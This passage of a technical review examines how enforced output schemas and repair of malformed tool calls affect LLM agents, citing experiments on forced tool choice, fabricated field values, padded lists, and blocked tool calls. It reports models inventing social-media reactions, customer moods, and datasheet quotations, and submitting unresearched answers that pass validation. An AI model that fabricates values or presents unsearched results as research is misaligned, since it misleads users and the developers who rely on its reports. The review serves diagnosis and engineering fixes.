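| 0.6 billion | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 billion | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 72.5% |

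Under the restriction, all three models got better at choosing a tool and worse at declining to call one. When no tool fits, every wrong answer under the restriction is the name of a real tool. The smallest model would therefore have made a needless call on 64.5% of the requests that no tool fit, and a validator would have accepted all of those calls.

### Separating the stop from the restriction

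Because a grammar also determines where an answer ends, Lee used the stopped condition to separate that effect from the blocking of tokens.

In the smallest model's Korean results, two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Lee translated the requests into Korean and left the tool names and instructions in English. With unrestricted output, the model declined correctly in 64.0% of cases. Stopping the answer after one line lowered this to 44.0%, and adding the restriction as well raised it to 63.5%. A study that compared only the unrestricted and restricted conditions would have found almost no effect.

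The stop also accounts for most of the 4-billion-parameter model's improvement at choosing tools in English. When generating freely, this model often named several tools at once, which Lee scored as wrong. The stop raised its score by 53.7 points, and the restriction added another 5.9.

### What the rescued answers looked like before

Across the three models and both languages, Lee collected 6,000 answers per condition to requests that no tool fitted. In the stopped condition, 2,463 were wrong. The restriction turned 698 of these into a correct "None". Without the restriction, 545 of the 698 had no readable answer and the other 153 had a readable but wrong one. The 698 did not include any correct decisions that the scoring rule had rejected, for instance because the model named a tool before writing "None".

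The restriction must also have turned about 1,180 correct abstentions into tool calls, because the total number of correct abstentions fell by 478 even though 698 tool calls became correct abstentions.

If an application receives an unreadable answer, it can ask the model again, ask the user or pass the request to a person. Under the restriction, it receives a tool name or "None" and cannot detect when the same model would otherwise have written something unreadable. In 545 cases the forced choice happened to be right, but the application still lost a sign that the model was struggling. In other cases the forced choice was a tool, which the application would have run. The share of answers naming a tool when none fitted was 17 to 24 percentage points higher with the restriction than without it for the two smaller models, but lower for the 4-billion model.

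The guarantee that masking alone cannot lower accuracy does not cover the spoiled abstentions, even though the prompt and the stopping point were the same, because the scoring accepted answers that the grammar did not. For example, "There is no suitable tool, so None" would count as correct, but the mask blocks its first word. The model must then begin with "None" or a tool name, and the tool name may be more probable at that point.

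### Allowed mass as a warning sign

Even if the mask removes the visible signs of confusion, the software might still detect confusion from the probabilities. Lee measured how much probability each model assigned to first tokens that cannot begin a permitted answer. This forbidden share is one minus the allowed mass.

When the forbidden share was below about 0.48, it did not predict how much the mask would reduce accuracy on a request. Above that threshold, the loss rose steeply. The threshold is a rough estimate, with a range of 0.32 to 0.52, and comes from an analysis that Lee added after seeing the results. A value near one half is plausible because the mask changes a greedy choice only when a forbidden token would have ranked first.

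The forbidden share would make a poor alarm, though. Within each model and language, it explained at most 16% of the variation between requests. Lee's figures for the 1.7-billion-parameter model cover requests that the model had declined correctly in both languages without the mask. The mask spoiled 220 of the English answers to those requests, and an alarm set at a forbidden share of 0.48 would have missed 195 of them.

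The missed cases include 15 of the 110 correct answers where forbidden tokens held less than 3% of the probability. The mask made these answers wrong, although it should have changed almost nothing. Spacing may explain this. Lee's measure treats a name as permitted with or without a leading space. If the actual grammar accepted only names without one, it would have blocked the most natural way to continue a prompt that ends in "tool:", and the measure would not have shown this.

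Chat formatting causes a bigger problem. Lee sent the prompts as raw text for the model to continue, so the next token was normally the start of the answer. Most applications instead use a chat template, which marks the user's and the model's turns. With a template, the models tended to repeat the cue first, as in "tool: None", but no permitted answer begins with "tool".

| Model and language | Median forbidden share, raw text | Median forbidden share, chat | Unreadable answers, raw text | Unreadable answers, chat |
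|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, English | 0.71 | 0.95 | 48.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion, Korean | 0.80 | 0.85 | 65.2% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion, English | 0.33 | 1.00 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.7 billion, Korean | 0.66 | 1.00 | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion, English | 0.27 | 0.99 | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| 4 billion, Korean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 18.8% | 0.0% |

With the chat template, the two larger models gave nearly all their probability to forbidden tokens on a typical request, even though almost all their answers were readable, so an alarm based on the first token would go off constantly. Measuring the probabilities where the tool's name begins, after any repeated cue, might work better.

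### How far the result carries

The same table weakens the main finding. Most of the answers that the restriction fixed had been unreadable, and with a chat template there would have been few unreadable answers to fix. The two larger models also declined more accurately with a chat template than with raw text. Lee acknowledges measuring the effects with a prompt format that developers would not choose for a real deployment. The results also come from one version of vLLM with one grammar library, and Lee warns against applying the numbers to other software.

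The restriction improved the router's average accuracy only because of the 4-billion model. Across both kinds of request and all six combinations of model and language, accuracy rose by 7.7 points from the free to the restricted condition. Without the 4-billion model, whose gain came mostly from no longer naming several tools, average accuracy fell by about 2.8 points.

The average also assumes half of all requests need no tool. For the smallest model in English, the restriction lowers overall accuracy if more than about 37% of requests need no tool, and otherwise raises it. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the threshold is about 30%. These figures treat a needless call and a missed call as equally bad, which is wrong for a tool that deletes files or spends money.

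It is also uncertain whether the restriction helps mainly by repairing unreadable output. Models that make more mistakes of any kind have more room to improve, which could also explain the gains. Lee compared the two explanations across 16 models in both languages. If the restriction specifically repaired unreadable answers, models with many of those should have gained more than models with many readable but wrong answers. Lee found no clear difference, and the total number of mistakes predicted the gains as well as the number of unreadable answers did.

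Lee argues that the 698 individual cases withstand this objection because they show what each answer looked like before it was rescued. But they are weaker evidence than they seem. Nearly half came from the smallest model's Korean requests, and 325 of those 330 had been unreadable. Unreadable answers made up nearly nine tenths of all that model's mistakes in Korean, so almost any method that rescued answers would have rescued mostly unreadable ones.

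An earlier experiment had more mixed results. Jonggeun Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, also used MetaTool and restricted four models' output to a JSON object containing one of the tool names or "None".

| Model | Correct "None", unrestricted | Correct "None", restricted | Right tool, unrestricted | Right tool, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
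| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% | 74.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6% | 72.3% | 58.6% | 70.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The columns for the right tool cover the benchmark requests that describe a user's situation. Jonggeun Lee and colleagues suggest that a list of permitted names biases a model towards calling a tool even when none is appropriate. Qwen2.5-3B's result fits this, but Qwen2.5-7B stayed level and both Llama models became much better at declining. The model that declined best before the restriction got worse by the most, and the two that declined worst improved, as the room-for-improvement explanation predicts. The experiment also had only two conditions, and the prompt asked for a brief explanation that the JSON object had no room for.

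### Fields that demand a value

A model can pick the right tool and still lack a value that the schema requires, such as the date of Leo's meeting. If valid calls are enforced, the model must ask the user for the value or invent it.

Models differ in how often they ask for clarification. Anthropic's *Define tools* recommends Claude Opus for ambiguous requests because it asks when needed, and warns that the smaller Haiku models "may infer missing parameters". *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents made up tool arguments instead of asking for them.

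*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when a form requires information that doesn't exist. Thirteen models saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. They answered in ordinary text, in JSON that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value in every field, or in JSON that required a real value.

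| Model | Invented a reaction: ordinary text | JSON with opt-out | JSON without opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always wrote in ordinary text that it had no evidence, but it invented a reaction every time the form did not allow that answer. The software did not enforce these forms, and Haiku broke them in all 40 attempts and Opus in 39 of 53, by explaining in ordinary text why they could not fill in the fields. A parser would treat these honest answers as format errors. A mask would have blocked them, but Usman ran enforcement only on open-weight models, so it is unclear what Haiku and Opus would have written instead.

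A schema that forces a value does the most damage where it permits only a short list of substantive answers. When GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed, it chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 attempts. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available".

Minimum list lengths create the same pressure. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items from real documents, such as the requests in an email. One email contained a single request, but the schema required at least three items. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model returned the request, another sentence from the email, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

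Barali and Paudel used the same prompt with and without enforcement, so the difference in results comes from the decoder. The first column below covers documents with fewer items than the minimum of three or five. The second covers documents with no items and a minimum of one.

| Condition | Lists with too many entries | Entries found in empty documents |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
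| Minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

Some of the rise under enforcement is unavoidable, because without an opt-out the mask rules out a list of the right length. Much of the padding would be hard to detect. When the schema stated the minimum without enforcing it, nearly half of the surplus entries passed a check that their text appeared in the document. In the same condition, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of overlong lists rose from under 50% to more than 80% when thinking was turned on. A search for typical phrases suggested that in almost 90% of the padded cases, its reasoning included a statement that there were too few items.

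### Leaving room for "not given"

Allowing "N/A" lowered the share of empty documents for which models invented entries from 82.4% to 30.0%, slightly below the level with no minimum. It helped less with longer lists, half of which still had too many entries. The two smallest models hardly used the option and padded more than 80% of their lists.

In Usman's enforced runs, an opt-out did not help. Five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could write "insufficient evidence" or leave fields empty. In about 200 attempts, they never did either in the three fields that described people's reactions. They opted out 12 times in a field about how controversial the post was, after inventing everything else. Usman concludes that the models knew about the option and chose not to use it where that would have meant giving no answer. But these models had already invented reactions in 82% to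 100% of their ordinary-text answers, so they may not have detected that the evidence was missing.

The two studies also offered the opt-out differently. Barali and Paudel added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to use "N/A" if information was not available. Their models also invented much less even without the opt-out. An opt-out seems to help models that can detect when information is missing and to do little for others. The clearest case is GPT-5.5 in Usman's test, which invented information 100% of the time without the option and never with it.

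The prompt that accompanies the schema can work against this. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, includes prompt instructions for filling required fields when the information is missing. Unless the schema specifies a default, a text field gets a hash sign and a field with a fixed list of values gets the first one. An application could recognize the hash sign as a placeholder, but the first value on a list looks like a real answer.

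Developers can also give the model a tool for asking the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) provides one called `ask_user`, whose only required argument is the question. A call to it is valid under the schema, so the model can ask for Leo's date even where enforcement requires a tool call. The model still has to detect that something is missing, and it may detect a missing value more easily than a missing tool. In one example in *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user told Qwen3-8B to "fill up my car" and the model asked how many liters. When the experimenters removed the refueling function, the model skipped the refueling without comment and started the engine.

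Another approach is to decide whether any tool applies before choosing one. Janghoon Lee (2026) tried this without masking in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, using 600 requests to an assistant with 70 actions on the user's device. The assistant should have passed 150 of these to a server. A keyword search always returns its closest match, and it sent 134 of those 150 to an action on the device. When a separate component first judged whether any of the 70 actions applied, only 12 were sent to the device. That version still chose the right final action for only 59.2% of all requests.

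## Agents that stop calling tools when their answer format is enforced

Enforcement can also cause the opposite mistake, in which an agent answers without calling a tool it needs. This can happen when a developer gives an agent tools and also enforces a schema on its final answer. Suppose a program asks an agent when Leo is next free and requires a JSON reply with a date and a time. The agent has to read Leo's calendar before it can answer. If the software enforces the answer schema from the first token, the agent can't request the calendar but still has to fill in a date and a time.

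Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found this problem in a working product, an agent that analyzes inquiries from foreign buyers. With an answer schema enforced, the agent repeatedly failed to look anything up, even when the task required it. The same model used its tools again when they removed only the schema.

### Tools, a schema, or both

Li and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4-mini and six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt contained an inquiry from a US importer about 2,000 reels of LED lights. The prompt told the model to search the web for the buyer's background, look up industry standards in a knowledge base, and base its analysis on the results. The answer schema required fields for the buyer's background, the product, recommendations and key findings.

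Each model received this prompt five times in each of three conditions. With tools but no schema, every model called a tool in every run. With the schema but no tools, the answers were valid in all but one run. With both, GPT-5.4-mini still called tools every time, but the six open-weight models never did.

Unlike in most of the earlier experiments on tool calls, the models were already making the calls they needed in the right format. Enforcing the answer schema made them skip those calls and give answers that fit the schema but weren't based on any research.

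### How the mask blocks the call

Li and colleagues traced the cause through SGLang's code, using a Qwen model. The developer's request includes the answer schema in the `response_format` setting. SGLang passes the schema to XGrammar, which builds a token mask that applies from the first token of the answer.

The answer is a JSON object, so it has to start with an opening brace, but Qwen models start a tool call with the tag `<tool_call>`. The mask blocks the tag's `<`, so the model has to write the brace instead. It must then fill in the object's fields until the object is complete, which ends the reply without a chance to make a call.

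Li and colleagues found that the mask blocks `<` at the start of the answer, of a field name and of a value, the only positions they checked. Their conclusion that it blocks `<` throughout the answer is slightly too strong, because JSON allows the character inside a quoted string. This makes little practical difference, since a model that has reached a quoted string is already writing its answer, and a tag there would just be part of the field's text.

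The mask doesn't necessarily cover the model's reasoning. According to *SGLang parser*, a set of notes on the software, SGLang can let a model finish its hidden reasoning before enforcing JSON. The reasoning could therefore end with a plan to search the web, and the model would then be unable to call the search tool.

The guarantee that masking alone cannot lower accuracy doesn't apply here, because the correct next output is a tool call, which the grammar forbids.

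### Why instructions and training did not help

Li and colleagues tried several ways to restore the tool calls, but none raised the share of runs with a tool call above 0%. They told the model in the system prompt, and then in the user's message, that it had to use a tool. They fine-tuned models on up to 6,000 examples and tried reinforcement learning. They also cut the schema to between one and three fields.

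Instructions and training can only raise the tool-call tag's probability before masking, and the mask then sets it to zero, whether it was 1% or 99%. A shorter schema doesn't help either, because its answers also start with a brace.

They also set `tool_choice` to "required", which should force a tool call, and still saw none. This result is more surprising because the software enforces that setting too. SGLang's guide to tool calling, *tool parser*, says that SGLang uses a grammar to force the call. A request with both settings therefore has two conflicting grammars for the same output, one requiring a tool call and the other an answer. The answer schema evidently took priority in this test, but a developer of the software could have given priority to the tool call.

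According to he-yufeng in *fix* (2026), a proposed change to vLLM's code, the developers have made vLLM drop the answer schema when a request requires a tool call. The 0% result for required calls may therefore not apply to every version of vLLM.

### What the models wrote instead

Li and colleagues found four kinds of output when the models had to fill in the answer without doing any research, but they don't report how often each occurred.

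| Output | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields | `"key_findings": []` | A check for empty values |
| A pretended search | `"buyer_background": "Simulated Web Search Results"` | A search for words such as "simulated" |
| A search requested but not made | `"need_search": true` | Comparing the field with the log of tool calls |
| A plausible invention | A fluent account of the buyer | Only the log of tool calls, or checking the facts |

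Empty fields came mainly from gpt-oss-20b, and pretend searches came mainly from a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. A validator would accept all four kinds if the schema allowed those fields and values.

The checks on the text are unreliable because an empty list can be correct when there is nothing to report, and a model that invents search results may not label them as simulated. Requiring at least one key finding would prevent empty lists but could make things worse, because the model might invent a finding that looks real, much as Barali and Paudel's models padded their lists.

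A log of tool calls is more useful because it would reveal all four. The task can't be done without a search, so a run with no calls has failed whatever the answer contains. An application could check the log for calls before showing the answer.

### The "priority" explanation

Li and colleagues also hypothesize that a model that has to satisfy a schema and choose an action may prioritize the schema and neglect the action. They call this Constraint Priority Inversion, but name the mask as the main cause of the missing calls.

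The main evidence for the hypothesis is the output with `"need_search": true`, in which the model seems to identify the need for a search but doesn't make one. The mask already explains this. The schema in the main test has no such field and forbids extra ones, so the output must come from a run with a different schema. If that schema included a field for whether a search was needed, the model filled it in correctly and had no other way to indicate the need.

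They also argue that the cause probably lies in the models, because the calls disappeared under both SGLang and vLLM. But both programs used XGrammar to build the mask, so this comparison can't rule out the mask.

A fourth condition would have tested the hypothesis directly by giving the model its tools and a prompt asking for an answer in JSON, but no mask. If the model stopped calling tools, that would be evidence for a conflict of priorities. If it kept calling them, the mask would be enough to explain the whole effect.

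### How far the finding reaches

Li and colleagues describe tasks from five areas of business, but they compared models using only the prompt about LED lights, run five times per condition. Zero calls in five runs is compatible with a true call rate as high as 45%. They ran more than 200 further queries, covering other companies and markets, on one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which never called a tool.

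The sample size hardly matters for the traced Qwen setup, because the mask makes the call impossible. It matters more for the other models, which may write their calls differently. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing* lists the formats of many model families. Mistral models open a call with a marker in square brackets, and gpt-oss uses separate channels for different kinds of output. Some Llama models write calls as JSON, which starts with the permitted brace. A mask for the answer would allow that brace but then require the answer's field names instead of a tool's name. The mask would probably block the call in all these formats, but Li and colleagues traced only the Qwen tag.

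Two of the six open-weight models also ran on commercial cloud services, which may have used different software. Li and colleagues suggest that, for GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI may use instructions instead of a mask, or a grammar that allows tool calls. The grammar seems more likely, since OpenAI's Structured Outputs uses constrained decoding.

Other users have reported the same fault. He-yufeng describes it in vLLM's default setting, where the model chooses whether to call a tool. In *Tools not working when providing a schema via format=*, AlexysGromard reports it in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The tool ran only when no schema was provided.

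### A right answer from an unopened document

The failure is harder to spot when the answer is correct. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) found such a case while testing models for a service that extracts values from datasheets, the documents in which manufacturers list a component's properties. The agent had tools for opening a datasheet, reading its sections and searching its text. Ye and Lin scored each answer against the datasheet.

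A Qwen model passed this check without calling any tools. The developers had set an answer schema in every request. With Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the final turn, so the agent could use its tools first. With Qwen, which ran on vLLM, the schema constrained the output from the first token. The model gave the right value but made up a quotation from the datasheet to go with it. A person found the problem by reading the log of tool calls.

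It is unclear how the model got the values right. It may have known some of them from its training data, but it seems more likely that the prompts leaked them. A later code review found this leak, and the runs without tool calls date from before Ye and Lin fixed it. Recall from training also seems less likely because a newer Qwen model, tested separately without access to the datasheets, got none of five questions right. The leak doesn't affect the finding that the mask had disabled the tools.

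Models can also give right answers from memory. When given the same test without datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 17 of 25 questions and got 7 right. Six of the seven correct answers were about a widely documented pressure sensor, and all seven came with an invented quotation. A score based only on the value would count these answers as successful extractions.

Ye and Lin wrote a simple rule that flags any correct extraction in which the agent never opened or searched the datasheet. It raised no false alarms on 207 normal extractions. It also caught all 25 runs in which they had withheld the reading tools from Claude, but it was almost certain to, because it checks whether the agent used those tools.

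The rule checks only for missing calls, not whether the agent read the right document. When Ye and Lin secretly supplied a motor driver's datasheet instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 mostly declined to answer, but they gave wrong answers in 6 of 50 runs. The rule can't flag these runs because the agents had used their tools normally.

### Searching first and formatting afterwards

To fix this, Li and colleagues split the work into two passes. The model first works with its tools and no schema, then gets the results and the schema but can no longer call tools. In their product, the share of sessions with a tool call rose from 0% to 100%, with five to eight calls per session, and all the answers were still valid.

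They report that end-to-end success also rose from 0% to 100%, but they count a session as successful if it includes a tool call and a valid answer, which doesn't show that the answer was right. The second pass can still introduce mistakes, as happened when Reddy and colleagues had models turn correct drafts into JSON. The model must also still fill every required field, even if the search found nothing. The extra pass takes more time, and the model has to process the original request again along with all the tool results.

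### Making the answer a tool call

Ye and Lin removed the answer schema from the request and gave the agent a tool for submitting its answer. The answer then has the same format as any other tool call, so the model can choose between reading more and submitting. After this change, Qwen used the datasheet about as much as the other models. A developer describes the same workaround in *How can I use function calling with response format*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The application takes the arguments of the last call as the final answer and stops.

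This method fails if the model never submits. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B produced no result in 17 of 75 runs, mainly because it planned the final call in its reasoning and then ended its turn without making it. With reasoning turned off, this fell to 1 of 75. The application can at least detect these failures, because no answer arrives.

### Grammars that leave room for a call

A third remedy changes the grammar so that everything stays in one pass. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes a format called `or`, which accepts any one of several alternatives. A developer can make the answer schema one alternative and a tool call in the model's own syntax another. The mask then permits both the answer's opening brace and the tool call's opening tag at the first step.

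The model still can't start with ordinary text. If it tends to write "I'll look up the buyer first" before a call, the mask blocks that sentence, and the model has to start with the tag or the brace. It might then produce the brace more often than it would without a mask. Li and colleagues didn't test this kind of grammar.

### What current software does

The fault was still present in mid-2026. He-yufeng's proposed fix for vLLM remained open at the end of May, although one reviewer had approved it. The fix would drop the answer schema whenever the model is free to choose a tool. The model could then call tools, but nothing would enforce the format of its final answer, so malformed answers could reappear.

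Another vLLM developer, Ace Eldeib, described a different result. For some models, a request that combined strict tool schemas with an answer schema failed with an error message. This stops the application, but the developer finds out about the conflict immediately.

Newer software can support tool calls and an enforced answer format together. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes an option in Dynamo, the company's software for serving models, that lets a model produce either a tool call or a final answer that follows a schema. The option is off by default. A proposed change to vLLM would put gpt-oss's answer schema in the same grammar as its tool calls.

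Neither vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide nor SGLang's warns that an answer schema can block tool calls, so developers may not learn about the conflict from the documentation. They can check for it by sending a few requests that require a tool, with and without the answer schema, and counting the tool calls in the log.

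## Repairing or retrying malformed calls afterwards

Post-hoc repair can't block a tool call the way an enforced answer schema can, because the software steps in only after the model has written freely. The software can then clean the call, guess at a correction, or have the model regenerate it. Cleaning changes only the formatting, for instance by removing a code fence or adding a final brace. Guessing changes the content. The software may convert a value to another type, fill in a default, drop a field that the schema doesn't list, or replace a wrong name with the most similar permitted one. Regenerating means sending the error message to the model and letting it write the call again.

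### A misspelled safety option

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. A user asks which files would disappear if they emptied the folder "old-invoices". The agent has a tool called `delete_files`, which takes a folder and an optional setting called `dry_run`. If `dry_run` is true, the tool only lists the files. If the call leaves it out, the tool treats it as false and deletes them. The model chooses the right tool and the right setting, but it misspells the setting's name and wraps the call in a code fence:

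```json
{
  "tool": "delete_files",
  "arguments": {"folder": "old-invoices", "dryrun": true}
}
```

Cleaning removes only the code fence, so the misspelled field name remains. If the schema forbids unknown fields, the validator then rejects the call and the files are safe.

A program that guesses might drop the unknown field `dryrun`. Because the rest of the call is valid, the tool would then delete the files. A program that looks for the most similar permitted name would correctly change `dryrun` to `dry_run`. But if the model had written `preview`, no permitted name would be close, and the program would have to drop the field or reject the call.

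The software might request a new call by sending the model the message "unknown field `dryrun`, permitted fields are `folder` and `dry_run`". The model would probably correct the spelling, but it could also satisfy the validator by leaving the field out, and the second attempt would then delete the files.

| What the software does | What happens to the files | What a log of calls and errors shows |
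|---|---|---|
| Removes the fence, rejects the unknown field | Nothing | An error that names `dryrun` |
| Drops the unknown field | Deleted | An ordinary deletion |
| Picks the most similar name | Listed | An ordinary dry run |
| Retries, and the model corrects the spelling | Listed | An error, then a dry run |
| Retries, and the model omits the field | Deleted | An error, then a deletion |

A developer can end up in the second row without installing any repair tool. Verma (2026) points out in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against a schema, converts types and ignores unknown fields by default. With those defaults, the misspelled call would pass validation once the fence was removed, and no error would appear anywhere.

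### Where cleaning becomes guessing

OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many different models, offers a feature that automatically cleans up their outputs. According to OpenRouter's guide, *Response Healing*, the feature removes code fences and surrounding prose, adds missing brackets and deletes stray commas. Atallah (2025) reported in *Response Healing* that, across millions of requests for structured output, the share of outputs that parsed rose from 88.0% to 99.98% for Qwen3 235B and from 82.5% to 97.4% for DeepSeek Chat v3.1, while GPT-5 Nano stayed at 99.96%.

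These figures cover syntax only. Atallah adds that tool calls contain few syntax errors but often break their schemas, which this kind of cleaning doesn't fix. OpenRouter did the analysis without saving any outputs, so it can't check whether the repaired ones were right.

Even adding a missing bracket can mean guessing what the model was going to write. If the model hits its length limit while writing Leo's meeting, the text might end at `"duration_minutes": 3`. Closing the object would produce a three-minute meeting, although the model may have been about to write 30. If a deletion request broke off just before `dry_run`, closing it would delete the files. OpenRouter says its feature can't repair outputs cut off at the limit, but the Python package *json_repair* tries to complete truncated values and fills missing ones with an empty string or a null.

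Given a schema, the package also turns "1" into 1 and "yes" into true, fills in missing fields and drops fields that the schema forbids, even when the JSON was readable to begin with. In its "salvage" mode, it can fill a required field with the first permitted value, and it drops list entries that it can't repair. The documentation includes a list of two scores, one of which is "N/A". Salvage mode would drop that entry, and a program that averaged the scores would have no sign that one was missing. A strict mode raises an error for broken JSON instead of repairing it, but developers can't combine it with a schema.

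### What the code fences hid

Verma tested regeneration on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. A three-step program listed the people and things in a question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. At each step, the prompt included a schema and asked for JSON without code fences, but nothing enforced either requirement. If Pydantic rejected an output, the software sent the error back to the model, which could try again up to three times. The main analysis covers 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed.

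| Failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Value over or under a length limit | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that doesn't match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the permitted list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 dominates these totals, with 878 of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.5% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 on 4.9%.

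Verma then removed the fences from the 681 fenced outputs and validated the contents. Only 48.0% passed. Of the 354 that failed, 327 exceeded a length limit, 26 had a badly formed identifier and one was missing a field. Counting every removed fence as a successful repair would have been wrong for more than half of the outputs.

The fences also made the retries less useful. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts had a fence, despite the instruction. After one error message, 240 second attempts were valid and 165 still had a fence. No attempt after the second had one, and 451 of the 475 eventually passed. The other 24 ran out of retries. In each of these, the same field was too long in both the first and last attempts. The parser failed at the fence before the length could be checked, so the first error messages reported only unreadable JSON. In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the length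 error just once before its retries ran out.

Across all models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parsing error, even though the object inside the code fence also broke the schema. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but hasn't tested whether this would save any retries.

Many of these structural errors did not mean that the model was confused. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by writing texts that were slightly too long, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma validated the same outputs against higher limits, all 18 length errors disappeared. A retry may work better than a mask for this kind of error, because it lets the model shorten the text. A mask that enforced the limit would have to close the string at character 250, possibly mid-sentence.

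Fixing other errors requires a choice that the schema doesn't settle. Asked for an identifier for a street address, a GPT-5.6 model wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which broke the rule that identifiers start with a letter. Verma notes that `building_888_7th_avenue` would be valid, but nothing in the task specifies that form. A retry would produce a valid identifier, but it might not match the one another part of the program uses for the same building.

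In total, the retries turned 679 of 704 failed first attempts into valid outputs. That is close to what enforcement achieves, but Verma didn't check whether the contents were right, so the study can't show how many of the 679 were wrong. Every retry included the error message, so the results don't separate the benefit of the message from that of another try.

### Trying again with and without an explanation

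Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who later wrote *The Format Tax*, did separate them in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper. They compared the providers' own enforcement with two kinds of retry, one that started afresh and one that included the validator's errors, on 9,558 real schemas from JSONSchemaBench, a benchmark introduced in *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025). Each kind allowed up to five retries. They measured coverage, the share of schemas for which a method produced a valid output. The times are averages per schema.

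| Model | Provider's enforcement | First attempt, no enforcement | Retries without errors | Retries with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 50.2% (1.7 s) | 86% | 94% (4.1 s) | 94% (3.6 s) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% (1.9 s) | 91% | 97% (3.2 s) | 98% (3.1 s) |

The abstract of *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports 95% coverage with validator feedback, compared with as little as 50% for popular constrained decoders, and says the feedback approach typically adds one to three seconds. But feedback accounts for only a little of that coverage, because GPT-5 nano's first attempts were already valid for 86% of the schemas, and retries without feedback did almost as well as retries with it.

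Most of the gap comes from schemas that the enforcement software couldn't handle. Lee and colleagues attribute this to incomplete software and to rules that the context-free grammars these tools use can't express, such as a field that is required only when another has a certain value. On the hardest group of schemas from GitHub, GPT-5 nano's coverage was 9.5% with enforcement and 92.1% with feedback. On Glaiveai2K, a group of function-calling schemas, coverage was 97.0% with enforcement and 98.8% with feedback, so it is a weak reason to prefer retries for ordinary tool calls.

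Coverage also measures only whether calls are valid. Retrying without feedback doesn't change the odds between right and wrong valid calls, because it is the rejection sampling described earlier. It does need some randomness, since greedy decoding would normally repeat the same malformed output. Feedback changes the prompt, so it can shift the odds in either direction.

Explaining an error seems to help more when the explanation adds new information. Feedback raised coverage by about four to six points on the two hardest groups of schemas and hardly at all on most others. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) recommends that a validator report where the failure occurred, what it found and what it expected. In a test with 15 games, raw error messages brought no further gain between four and eight model calls, while structured feedback kept improving a Llama model's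 results up to six calls.

### Whether repaired calls do the right thing

A few experiments score the content of repaired calls. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) tested an automatic search for rules that rewrite common mistakes before a call reaches its function, for example by changing the argument name `expression` to `math_expression`. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, better prompts alone raised the share of exactly correct calls by 5.8 points, and prompts combined with rewriting rules raised it by 14.2. Guessing the intended call can therefore work well when the same mistake recurs and has one obvious correction. In the earlier experiment with merged tools, executing the calls as they were evidently intended also greatly raised success.

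*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) comes closest to measuring what happens to the removed format errors. The experimenters rename parts of a tool's interface, let a model call it, and ask for a repair only if validation flags the call. They score the original, renamed and repaired stages against the correct call. Valid calls don't change, so any rise in accuracy from the renamed stage to the repaired stage comes from malformed calls that became correct. Dividing that rise by the share of calls flagged as invalid would give the fraction of structural errors that became correct calls, which can't be calculated from the two headline accuracies alone.

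The repair prompt can itself encourage the model to make up values. In this experiment, it instructs the model to infer every required field from the conversation, even if the faulty call was empty. This works if the user gave the information, but otherwise it pushes the model to make something up, as Usman's forms without an opt-out do.

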